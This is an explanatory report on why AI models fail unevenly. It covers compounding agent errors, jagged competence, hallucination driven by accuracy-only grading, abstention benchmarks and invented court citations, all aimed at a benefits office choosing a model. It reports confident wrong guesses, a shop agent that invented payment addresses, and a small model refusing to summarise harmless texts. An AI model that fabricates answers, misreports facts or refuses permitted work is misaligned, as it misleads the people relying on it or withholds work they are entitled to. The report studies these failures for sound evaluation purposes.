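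Part of such a drop is arithmetic. If a model meets each of ten constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 35% of the time. To find out whether combining steps is itself the problem, a tester has to compare the model's score on the combined task with the product of its scores on the separate steps. Suppose the office's model is right 95% of the time on each of household composition, deductions and the state's income threshold. It should then be right on about 86% of the cases that involve all three. If it is right on only 60%, it probably lacks the skill of combining the rules, and explaining each rule better may not help much.

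Small errors also accumulate over a long task. If every step succeeds with probability p, and the task fails as soon as any step does, the chance of completing n steps is

success = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

To complete 95% of 30-step tasks, a model would need to get about 99.8% of steps right.

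The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody repairs an error. Recovery changes the result a great deal. If e is the error rate per step and c is the share of errors that the agent, a tool or a person catches and repairs in time, then

success = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If a model makes errors on 2% of steps, repairing 80% of those errors raises its chance of completing a 30-step task from 55% to 89%. People do some of this repair work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI's agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

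The formula is also too pessimistic when errors cluster in certain cases. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right in nine out of ten tasks, but 81% in the tenth because it involves a gap. The model averages 98% per step, but it will complete about 87% of 30-step tasks, and about four in five of its failures will be on tasks that involve the gap.

The formula overestimates success when a model gets worse during a task. If success per step is 98% for the first 15 steps and 95% for the next 15, only 34% of tasks succeed. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, web agents' success rates fell from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interactions, even though the information they needed was still available. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. Software agents in long conversations reread files and repeated tool calls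 that had already failed.

Figures from OpenAI allow a rough check on the formula. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks for the company's staff without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October results as 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If a task twice as long were just two shorter tasks in a row, the success rate would fall from 46% to about 21%. The agents may have done better than this because they recovered from errors, because their failures clustered, or because researchers gave them only the long tasks they expected to go well.

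Recovery works only if someone notices the error, and errors of judgement are hard to notice because each step can look fine. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an agent that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. When customers asked for tungsten cubes, it decided to sell metal objects but didn't look up what they cost, so it sold them at a loss. It also sometimes made up the address for payments, so the money could not arrive.

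Knowing when to stop requires judgement too. In one study that Albayaydh and colleagues cite, giving ten leading agents more reasoning or more attempts at each task didn't reliably improve the results. With more attempts, the agents often couldn't tell which one had succeeded.

An apparent missing skill may also be a choice that an instruction can change. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, examined whether 22 models left things out because they couldn't do them. Most of the lost marks were for things that the models did correctly when told to. The models still chose their own replies over alternatives of similar length 92.8% of the time. When explaining why they had left out practical resources, they explicitly defended the omission 39.4% of the time. If the office's model keeps leaving the appeal deadline out of its letters, the first thing to try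 is an instruction to include it.

### Uneven competence

A manager can judge an employee by a few examples, because someone who can handle the hardest benefits cases can almost certainly handle the easy ones. Judging a model this way is much less safe. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models as "jagged", meaning they perform at expert level on many difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. Toner traces the term to a study by Ethan Mollick and colleagues.

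That study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), was a field experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. In one part, they did 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as thinking up products and writing marketing copy. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

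For the other part, the researchers chose a problem they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. The consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The figures alone suggested the wrong answer, but the notes contained the details needed to correct it. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60–70% of those with it. Like the caseworkers in Los Angeles, many of the consultants evidently didn't notice when the model was wrong. The experiment used a single problem of this kind and a model from 2023, so it can't show how common such problems are today.

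Current agents are still uneven, even within one field. OpenAI estimated that, between August 1 and October 18, 2026, its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Skill may not explain the whole difference, since some kinds of task are longer or have less clear instructions. But a manager who judged the agents by how well they monitored training runs would have greatly overestimated how often they could write this code without help.

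It is hard to tell why a large model's skills are uneven, because nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps it computes. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by using an artificial game and small neural networks of about 40,000 parameters. Each board spreads four weights over five slots. If the total in slot 1 is 24 or more, the board is high and switches a hidden mode on. If the total is 12 or less, the board is low and switches the mode off. Anything in between leaves the mode unchanged. The mode sets the odds for the next board, which the networks had to predict.

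The networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, well below the pass mark of 0.01. But on some sequences that Tsiokos constructed, such as one high or low board followed by several in between, the predictions were about as wrong as if the network had the mode backwards. Tsiokos also checked a later set of three networks on all 24,435 possible boards. Of the boards that a network put in the wrong category, between 88% and 100% had a slot-1 total within one unit of a threshold, compared with only 4% of all boards.

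Some networks also learned to report the totals. On several hundred boards, the slot-1 total they reported was in the correct category but their prediction fitted a different category, much like a model that states a rule and then misapplies it. Feeding the reported totals into the prediction reduced the misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17, depending on the network and the method.

Networks this small may have little in common with language models, and Tsiokos leaves open whether the results carry over. But the results do suggest an easy test. The office could test the model on families whose income is a few dollars above or below a limit, since a sample of ordinary cases would contain few of them.

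Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of the best models is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 major works, and neither Mollick nor other AI models found major errors in it. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game. The model also wrote confident readings of the poems' rhythm and wording that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but it found none of them on its own.

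Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions. His evidence is also a handful of projects that he chose and judged himself. OpenAI's 25% success rate on serving code shows that agents still often fail at tasks with a more definite result. Mollick's examples are most relevant to an office that wants a model to write a guide for clients. The guide could be accurate throughout but make the one deadline that matters hard to find, and a test made up of questions with right answers wouldn't reveal this.

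### Is it worth mapping gaps that may soon close?

An office could reasonably decide not to spend weeks looking for gaps, because the next model may not have them. According to EconoTimes, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A list of failures made in March might have been badly out of date by October. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the best reported score rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months.

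OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give agents, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability. At 35%, agents still fail or need help on nearly two in three of the longer tasks. The higher average also doesn't show which tasks have become safe to hand over.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for measuring jaggedness and propose profiles and metrics for doing so. They expect these to help with safety, governance and usability as well as tracking progress. Measurement may become harder as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure.

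A new version of a model can also lose a skill that the old one had. Tsiokos took three networks that calculated every total correctly and trained them further on prediction alone. After a single update with a standard training method, they got only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences entirely right. Gentler updates did far less damage. The result is a reason to repeat old tests on a new model, including those that the previous one passed, though there is no reason to expect so large a loss in a commercial model.

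Rerunning the test cases takes much less work than writing them. The results go out of date when the model changes, but the office can use the same cases for each new version because a family's correct benefit stays the same until the rules change.

Waiting also costs money. The example office in which 50 errors a month reached clients was losing $10,000 a month. If a new model halved that loss after six months, the office would still lose $90,000 in the first year. Mapping the gaps would be worthwhile if it saved more than it cost, even if most of the map was obsolete by the end of the year. An office that uses the model only to put appointment letters into plain English would have much less to save, so waiting for a better model might make sense.

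## Wrong guesses in place of "I don't know"

A gap in the model's knowledge does the benefits office little harm if the model answers "I don't know", because a caseworker then looks up the answer. But the model often guesses instead, and the guess reads just like a correct answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

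The paper, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, argues that the first stage of training makes some such guesses unavoidable, and that the benchmarks developers use afterwards favour models that keep guessing.

### How training produces wrong guesses

Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to a huge body of text. The resulting base model gives a statement a probability that roughly matches how often such statements occur in that text.

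1. Assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and a model can repeat them, so the true error rate should be higher than the argument implies.

2. A model that rarely writes false statements must give them low probabilities. One could therefore use its probabilities to sort true statements from false ones, by accepting every statement above a certain probability. It follows that if this sorting fails for some kind of fact, the model must also write falsehoods about it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

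 error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

The sorting error is the error rate on a test where half the statements come from the training text and half are random falsehoods. V/E is the number of valid responses divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. This ratio is tiny for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero.

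3. Some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but nothing in a person's name reveals their birthday. If the text never mentions the date, sorting true from false is a coin toss. The sorting error is then close to 50%, and the model's error rate on such facts is close to 100%.

4. Facts that appear only once show how common the missing ones are. This step uses an idea of Alan Turing's, that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of any further birthday statements would then be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A base model that matches the text will supply dates for such people about as often, and nearly all will be wrong. Its error rate on birthdays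 should therefore be at least about 20%.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match the training text very poorly, so δ would be large. Adding some admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the proof already allows for them.

Many of the office's queries are about facts of this kind. A county's fax number for renewal forms follows no pattern, but a model that has never seen it can still produce a number with the right area code.

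A model can also make errors because it is poorly suited to a task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten separate times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. Language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

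### Why later training leaves the guesses in

Developers train a base model further before they release it, and this training could teach it to say "I don't know". Several methods do reduce wrong guesses. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so guessing never lowers a model's expected score, however unsure it is. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

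Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from popular rankings. Nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its instructions suggest that a fair answer containing false statements may score higher than "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and model versions, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to have made it worse.

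*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, despite giving far more wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, which shows that it scored lower in the first test because it abstained so often.

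### When an answer is worth the risk

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p)L

if it answers. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence t, one sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

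L = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, which is a slip.

The office can use the same rule to decide how sure the model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct draft saves $20 of a caseworker's time compared with an abstention, and an error that reaches a client costs $200. If reviewers miss 20% of wrong drafts, a wrong draft costs $40 on average, ignoring the time spent correcting the others. L is then 2, and the model should answer only if it is at least 67% likely to be right. If reviewers miss 80%, as the experiment with caseworkers in Los Angeles suggests they might, a wrong draft costs $160, L is 8 and the threshold rises to 89%.

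Writing the threshold into the model's instructions helps only partly. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only in base models, not in every language model as several writers have claimed. A system that answered questions using only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would be of little use to most people, so the practical problem is to reduce wrong guesses without losing too many right answers.

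Search reduces wrong answers, but a search can fail, and right-or-wrong grading then still rewards a guess. Models don't always guess in that case. The model that Vals AI asked about leftover benefits in Missouri, for example, abstained on the part it could not find.

The theory is less able to explain why models often invent references to books and articles. Most publications appear many times in the training text, on authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so few should be facts seen only once. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Recall failures could be part of the reason.

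The claim about grading is also less well supported than the claim about pretraining. Accuracy scores clearly reward guessing, but neither paper trains one model under the usual grading and another with penalties for wrong answers to see whether the second guesses less. Models tested on the same popular benchmarks also vary widely in how often they guess. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, in which the models could answer "NA" if they did not know the species. They made up an answer 34% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. Developers can evidently make a model more cautious without waiting for the benchmarks to change. GPT-5-nano also made up answers slightly less often than the much larger GPT-5, so an office can't assume that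 the most capable model guesses least.

### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with such a penalty. The paper is from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

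An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tried them on models from several companies, and revised or dropped any that were too easy or ambiguous. Each question has one short answer that an expert in the field might know. The models get no documents or search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, puts each answer into one of four groups. One question asks for the energy content of a ton of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it is less precise than the question requires, and 28.0 is incorrect. An answer such as "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers, then

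accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It sets the penalty L at 1, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, although its accuracy was 36%, compared with 39% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly and had a net score of about −10.

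Different models led in different domains. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Among models of known size, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

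The questions are all in English and draw mostly on sources from English-speaking countries, so the results may not apply to other languages. GPT-5 helped write the questions, which may also favour related models. Because abstaining carries no penalty, a model that never answered would have ranked fourth at launch, though every model actually attempted at least 42% of the questions.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It did not get 21% of the questions right, and about 12% (79 − 67) were wrong answers. The most knowledgeable model on the list therefore gave a wrong answer to about 57% (12/21) of the questions it did not get right.

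By the same calculation, Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025 answered 31% of all questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 49%. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate but gives far fewer wrong answers, even on a harder set of questions, because it knows far more of the answers. A model can also have a low hallucination rate and know very little. The lowest rate on version 1.1 is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting, but the next lowest is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A deployer needs to know both a model's accuracy and the share of all its answers that are wrong.

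Which model is better then depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A hypothetical second model gets 60% of questions right and 2% wrong, and abstains on the other 38%. Its hallucination rate is 5%, close to Argon's. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12L per hundred questions and the second model scores 60 − 2L. The scores are equal at L = 1.9, and the second model is better when L is higher.

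| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hypothetical cautious model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 1.9 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| 2 (office whose reviewers miss 20%) | 55 | 56 |
| 8 (office whose reviewers miss 80%) | −17 | 44 |

The office would have little reason to prefer either model if its reviewers were careful, but with poor reviewers it would do better with the cautious model, even though caseworkers would handle 38 of every 100 queries themselves. These percentages come from expert trivia questions answered without documents, so the office would need results from its own questions before choosing.

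### Can an outsider spot a wrong guess?

A caseworker who could tell which answers were guesses would need to check only those. The simplest way to tell would be to ask the model how confident it is. There is some reason to expect this to work, because base models' probabilities tend to be accurate. On multiple-choice questions, the base version of GPT-4 was right about as often as its probabilities implied. Later training can make the probabilities less accurate, and the confidence a model states in words may be less accurate still. Kalai and colleagues found in mid-2025 that most models had calibration errors (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions.

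Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a model with about 3 billion parameters that runs directly on Apple's devices and that outside developers can build into their apps. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, and 68% of its answers were both wrong and highly confident. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 47% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

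The model was also cautious about the wrong requests. It confidently answered 69% of 110 questions that rested on a false premise, such as questions about things that do not exist, but refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts.

The wrong answers did not look different either. The researchers measured 15 features that a user could see in 3,019 highly confident answers, including length, readability and hedging words. Software trained on these features to separate right answers from wrong ones did barely better than chance, scoring 55% on the same measure.

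Asking the question several times worked much better. A model with no stable fact to draw on tends to give different answers each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such contradictions as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to support any of its answers. Pandey and colleagues had the Apple model answer each question five times and abstain when the answers disagreed too much. On questions with false premises, confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%.

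On 103 ordinary factual questions, the check raised accuracy among the answers the model still gave from 43% to 83%, but the model now answered only 28% of the questions. Right answers fell from 44 to 24 and wrong ones from 59 to 5, a good trade whenever a wrong answer does more than about 0.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. The check also made the model do five times the work. The audit covers a single small model, and the researchers did not record which version they tested.

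Larger models show the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues had four of them answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether their two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. One can work out the wrong answers from the published scores with and without a penalty:

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
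| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

About a third of the wrong answers remained after the check in the first three models, and two thirds in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already abstained on a third of the questions, so it may have had fewer uncertain guesses for the check to catch.

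Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question doesn't catch errors that the model makes consistently. Most of the models that gave Vietnam's old provinces, for example, would probably do so five times in a row. Agreement between answers is evidence that the model has stored something, but that information may be out of date or false. An office that uses this check should first try it on questions with known answers and count how many wrong answers pass.

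Another model may catch some of these errors. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, tested two ways of using several models together. In one, other models comment on an answer and a final model uses their comments to decide whether to accept it. In the other, the other models supply rival answers with supporting passages, and the first model abstains if it changes its answer in most of the trials. In 9 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these methods beat all 11 older methods. The models tested are now old, and the approach is limited because models that learned from much the same web pages are likely to share some gaps.

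### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have relied on a model's fluent guesses in court without checking them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for research because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

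Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It had 149 entries in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). On May 17, 2026, it had 1,455. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that it had passed 2,000 by November 17. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. Penalties have also grown. By April 2026, a federal court in Oregon had imposed sanctions of more than $100,000 on one lawyer, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*.

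The database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, though in a few cases AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It misses fake citations that no court noticed, so, like the AI Incident Database, it can't provide an error rate. Some of the growth must come from wider use and closer checking.

A fake citation is one of the easier wrong guesses to catch, because anyone can look up whether a case exists, and in court the opposing lawyer has good reason to check. If a benefits office gives a client the wrong deadline, no opponent is checking its work, and the client may not learn of the mistake until the benefits stop.

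## Why an average score misleads, and how to match a model to a task

An office choosing a model is likely to start with a published ranking, assume that the benchmarks test the kind of work it does, and conclude that a model with one of the best overall scores will do that work well.

Models that beat their rivals on one benchmark usually beat them on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared models' results on 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark ranked the models in the same order. An office that knew nothing else about two models would therefore be right to prefer the one with the higher overall score, but it still wouldn't know whether that model could do the work, or whether a lower-ranked one would do it better.

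### First overall, behind on software

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee breaks the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra came first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. It set a record of 170 in maths, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company that bought the overall leader would therefore have got the weaker of the two for its own work.

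Even the subject scores describe a model only in relation to other models. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the maths and software scores come from subsets of the benchmarks in the main index, rescaled to the same level. Astra's higher score in maths means that it stands higher relative to other models in maths than in software, not that it solves a larger share of maths problems. Such strengths can last for years. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models did better at software than their overall index suggested, and worse at maths, though the gap in maths may be narrowing.

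The result also depends on whose benchmarks a buyer consults. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as state of the art in software engineering. On September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) showed Astra as level with Fable 5.1, both overall and on an index of coding agents, and as considerably cheaper. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on their own benchmark but called it bad at software engineering.

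Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field, so an office that looked only at the top of the ranking might never consider it.

### What counts as the same kind of work

Many of these benchmarks include little or none of the benefits office's work. GDPx, the benchmark that Kan and colleagues used, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and finance. Its makers left out government because they wanted the fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable.

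Choosing a benchmark from the same category as the task may not help much either. When Epoch AI sorted its 15 benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median correlation was 0.68 between two benchmarks in the same group and 0.79 between two in different groups. With so few benchmarks, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that one coding benchmark is an especially good guide to another.

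One reason may be that benchmarks' labels are inaccurate. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated what individual benchmark questions require and found that many benchmarks also tested abilities their designers had not set out to measure, or had too few questions at some levels of difficulty. For example, a benchmark described as a test of reasoning might contain no hard reasoning questions, or might mostly test whether a model knows some chemistry.

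Epoch AI's staff tried the most direct check, giving models real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Those two roughly tie on the index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody could have predicted that gap from their index scores. These are one research group's tasks, and another employer might find a different gap or none.

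### More time on the long spans

Even a benchmark on the right subject can overstate how well a model will do on a task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why by comparing a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions whose answers the model has learned. For questions between them, the model has to infer an answer from the nearest ones it has learned, and this is less reliable when the pylons are farther apart, just as planks sag more on longer spans.

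Suppose that the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

This is called the inspection paradox. A walker who can accept an average of up to 6 metres would rely on the engineer's figure and wrongly decide to cross.

Gans turns this into a model of errors. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer drifts at random as one moves along the line (mathematicians call this Brownian motion), so one answer is a good guide to the answers nearby and a poor guide to those far away. The AI model knows the answer at scattered points and draws straight lines between them. For a task x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

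σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at both ends of a gap and largest in the middle. Over a gap of length X, it averages X/6. If the known points fall at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap would give.

A user who can't see the gaps has to accept or reject the model as a whole. Gans values each use at 1 − σ²/q, where q is the largest error at which using the model is still worthwhile. It is small when mistakes are costly or hard to check. Relying on the model blindly makes sense only if

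q ≥ 1/(3λ)

In the bridge example, a limit of 6 metres corresponds to q = 1. Using the model for every task is then worth 1 − 6.8/6, or −0.13 per task. Someone who could see the pylons and used the model only on the short spans would gain 0.67 on a fifth of the tasks, or 0.13 averaged over all of them. The same model therefore produces a gain instead of a loss when its user knows where it is reliable.

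Improving the model helps too. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, the average span the walker is on falls to 3.4 metres, and blind use is worth 0.43 per task. But the walker still spends 80% of the time on spans four times as long as the others. In this example, more training makes errors smaller everywhere but no more even.

The averages differ only because the engineer counts each span once, which gives 5, while the walker weights each span by its length, which gives 6.8. A benchmark that drew its questions in the same proportions as users ask them would also give 6.8. Gans's warning applies to benchmarks that take too many questions from areas the training data cover well.

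The result also holds only if users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If nine in ten of an office's questions fell on short spans, its average would be only 2.6 metres, and the published figure would be too pessimistic. This might be true of an office in Los Angeles if, as Vals AI guesses, training data cover California's rules well. A rural county's office could have almost all its questions on the long spans.

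The assumptions of Brownian motion and randomly placed points matter less. The exact doubling of the error depends on them, but whenever gaps vary in length, a user whose tasks are evenly spread will land in the long ones more often than a count of gaps implies. Gans's paper is theoretical, and nobody can use its numbers to correct a real benchmark score. But it explains how an office can be right both to distrust a model with a good average and to use it for some tasks.

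### Predictable errors

An office has to know where the short spans are before it can use only those. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, argue that predictability should matter more than reliability. They say a less accurate system whose failures follow a pattern is easier to use than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably.

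Suppose one model gets 92% of the office's 10,000 monthly queries right, and its 800 errors could be in any of them. Another gets 85% right, but all 1,500 of its errors are among the 2,000 queries about immigrants' eligibility. With the less accurate model, the office can send those 2,000 queries to a specialist and pass on the other 8,000 drafts, which contain no errors. With the more accurate model, it has to check all 10,000 drafts or accept 800 errors.

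No real model's errors will be divided so neatly, and predictable errors aren't enough to make a model useful, since a model that was always wrong would be perfectly predictable. The example works because the less accurate model is very good at four fifths of the work and the office can recognise the remaining fifth before the model answers.

Prunty and colleagues compare the usual benchmark score to a report that a high jumper cleared 85% of her attempts, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know how high the bar was. If we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three, even if nobody has seen her try. To make similar predictions about a model, we need to measure how demanding each task is and how demanding a task the model can handle. Most work requires measuring this for several abilities, because a single task can demand knowledge, logic and an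 understanding of other people.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues built a system for this called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. It works in five steps.

1. Experts write a rating guide for each of 18 kinds of demand, with levels from 0 (the task does not need it) to 5 and above. Eleven are broad abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The last two cover other things that make a question hard: atypicality, because a model may simply have memorised a common question, and volume. Ten easy additions marked all or nothing are harder than one, but they take no more skill at arithmetic.

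2. A language model applies the guides to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which gives 289,944 ratings. One question might ask where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This could rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate scale from 0 to 100 records how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.

3. The AI model under test answers the questions. For each kind of demand, the researchers plot how often it succeeds at each level, and they read its ability off the curve. In the standard theory of testing, ability is the level at which the chance of success is 50%.

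4. When a new task comes along, the language model rates it with the same guides.

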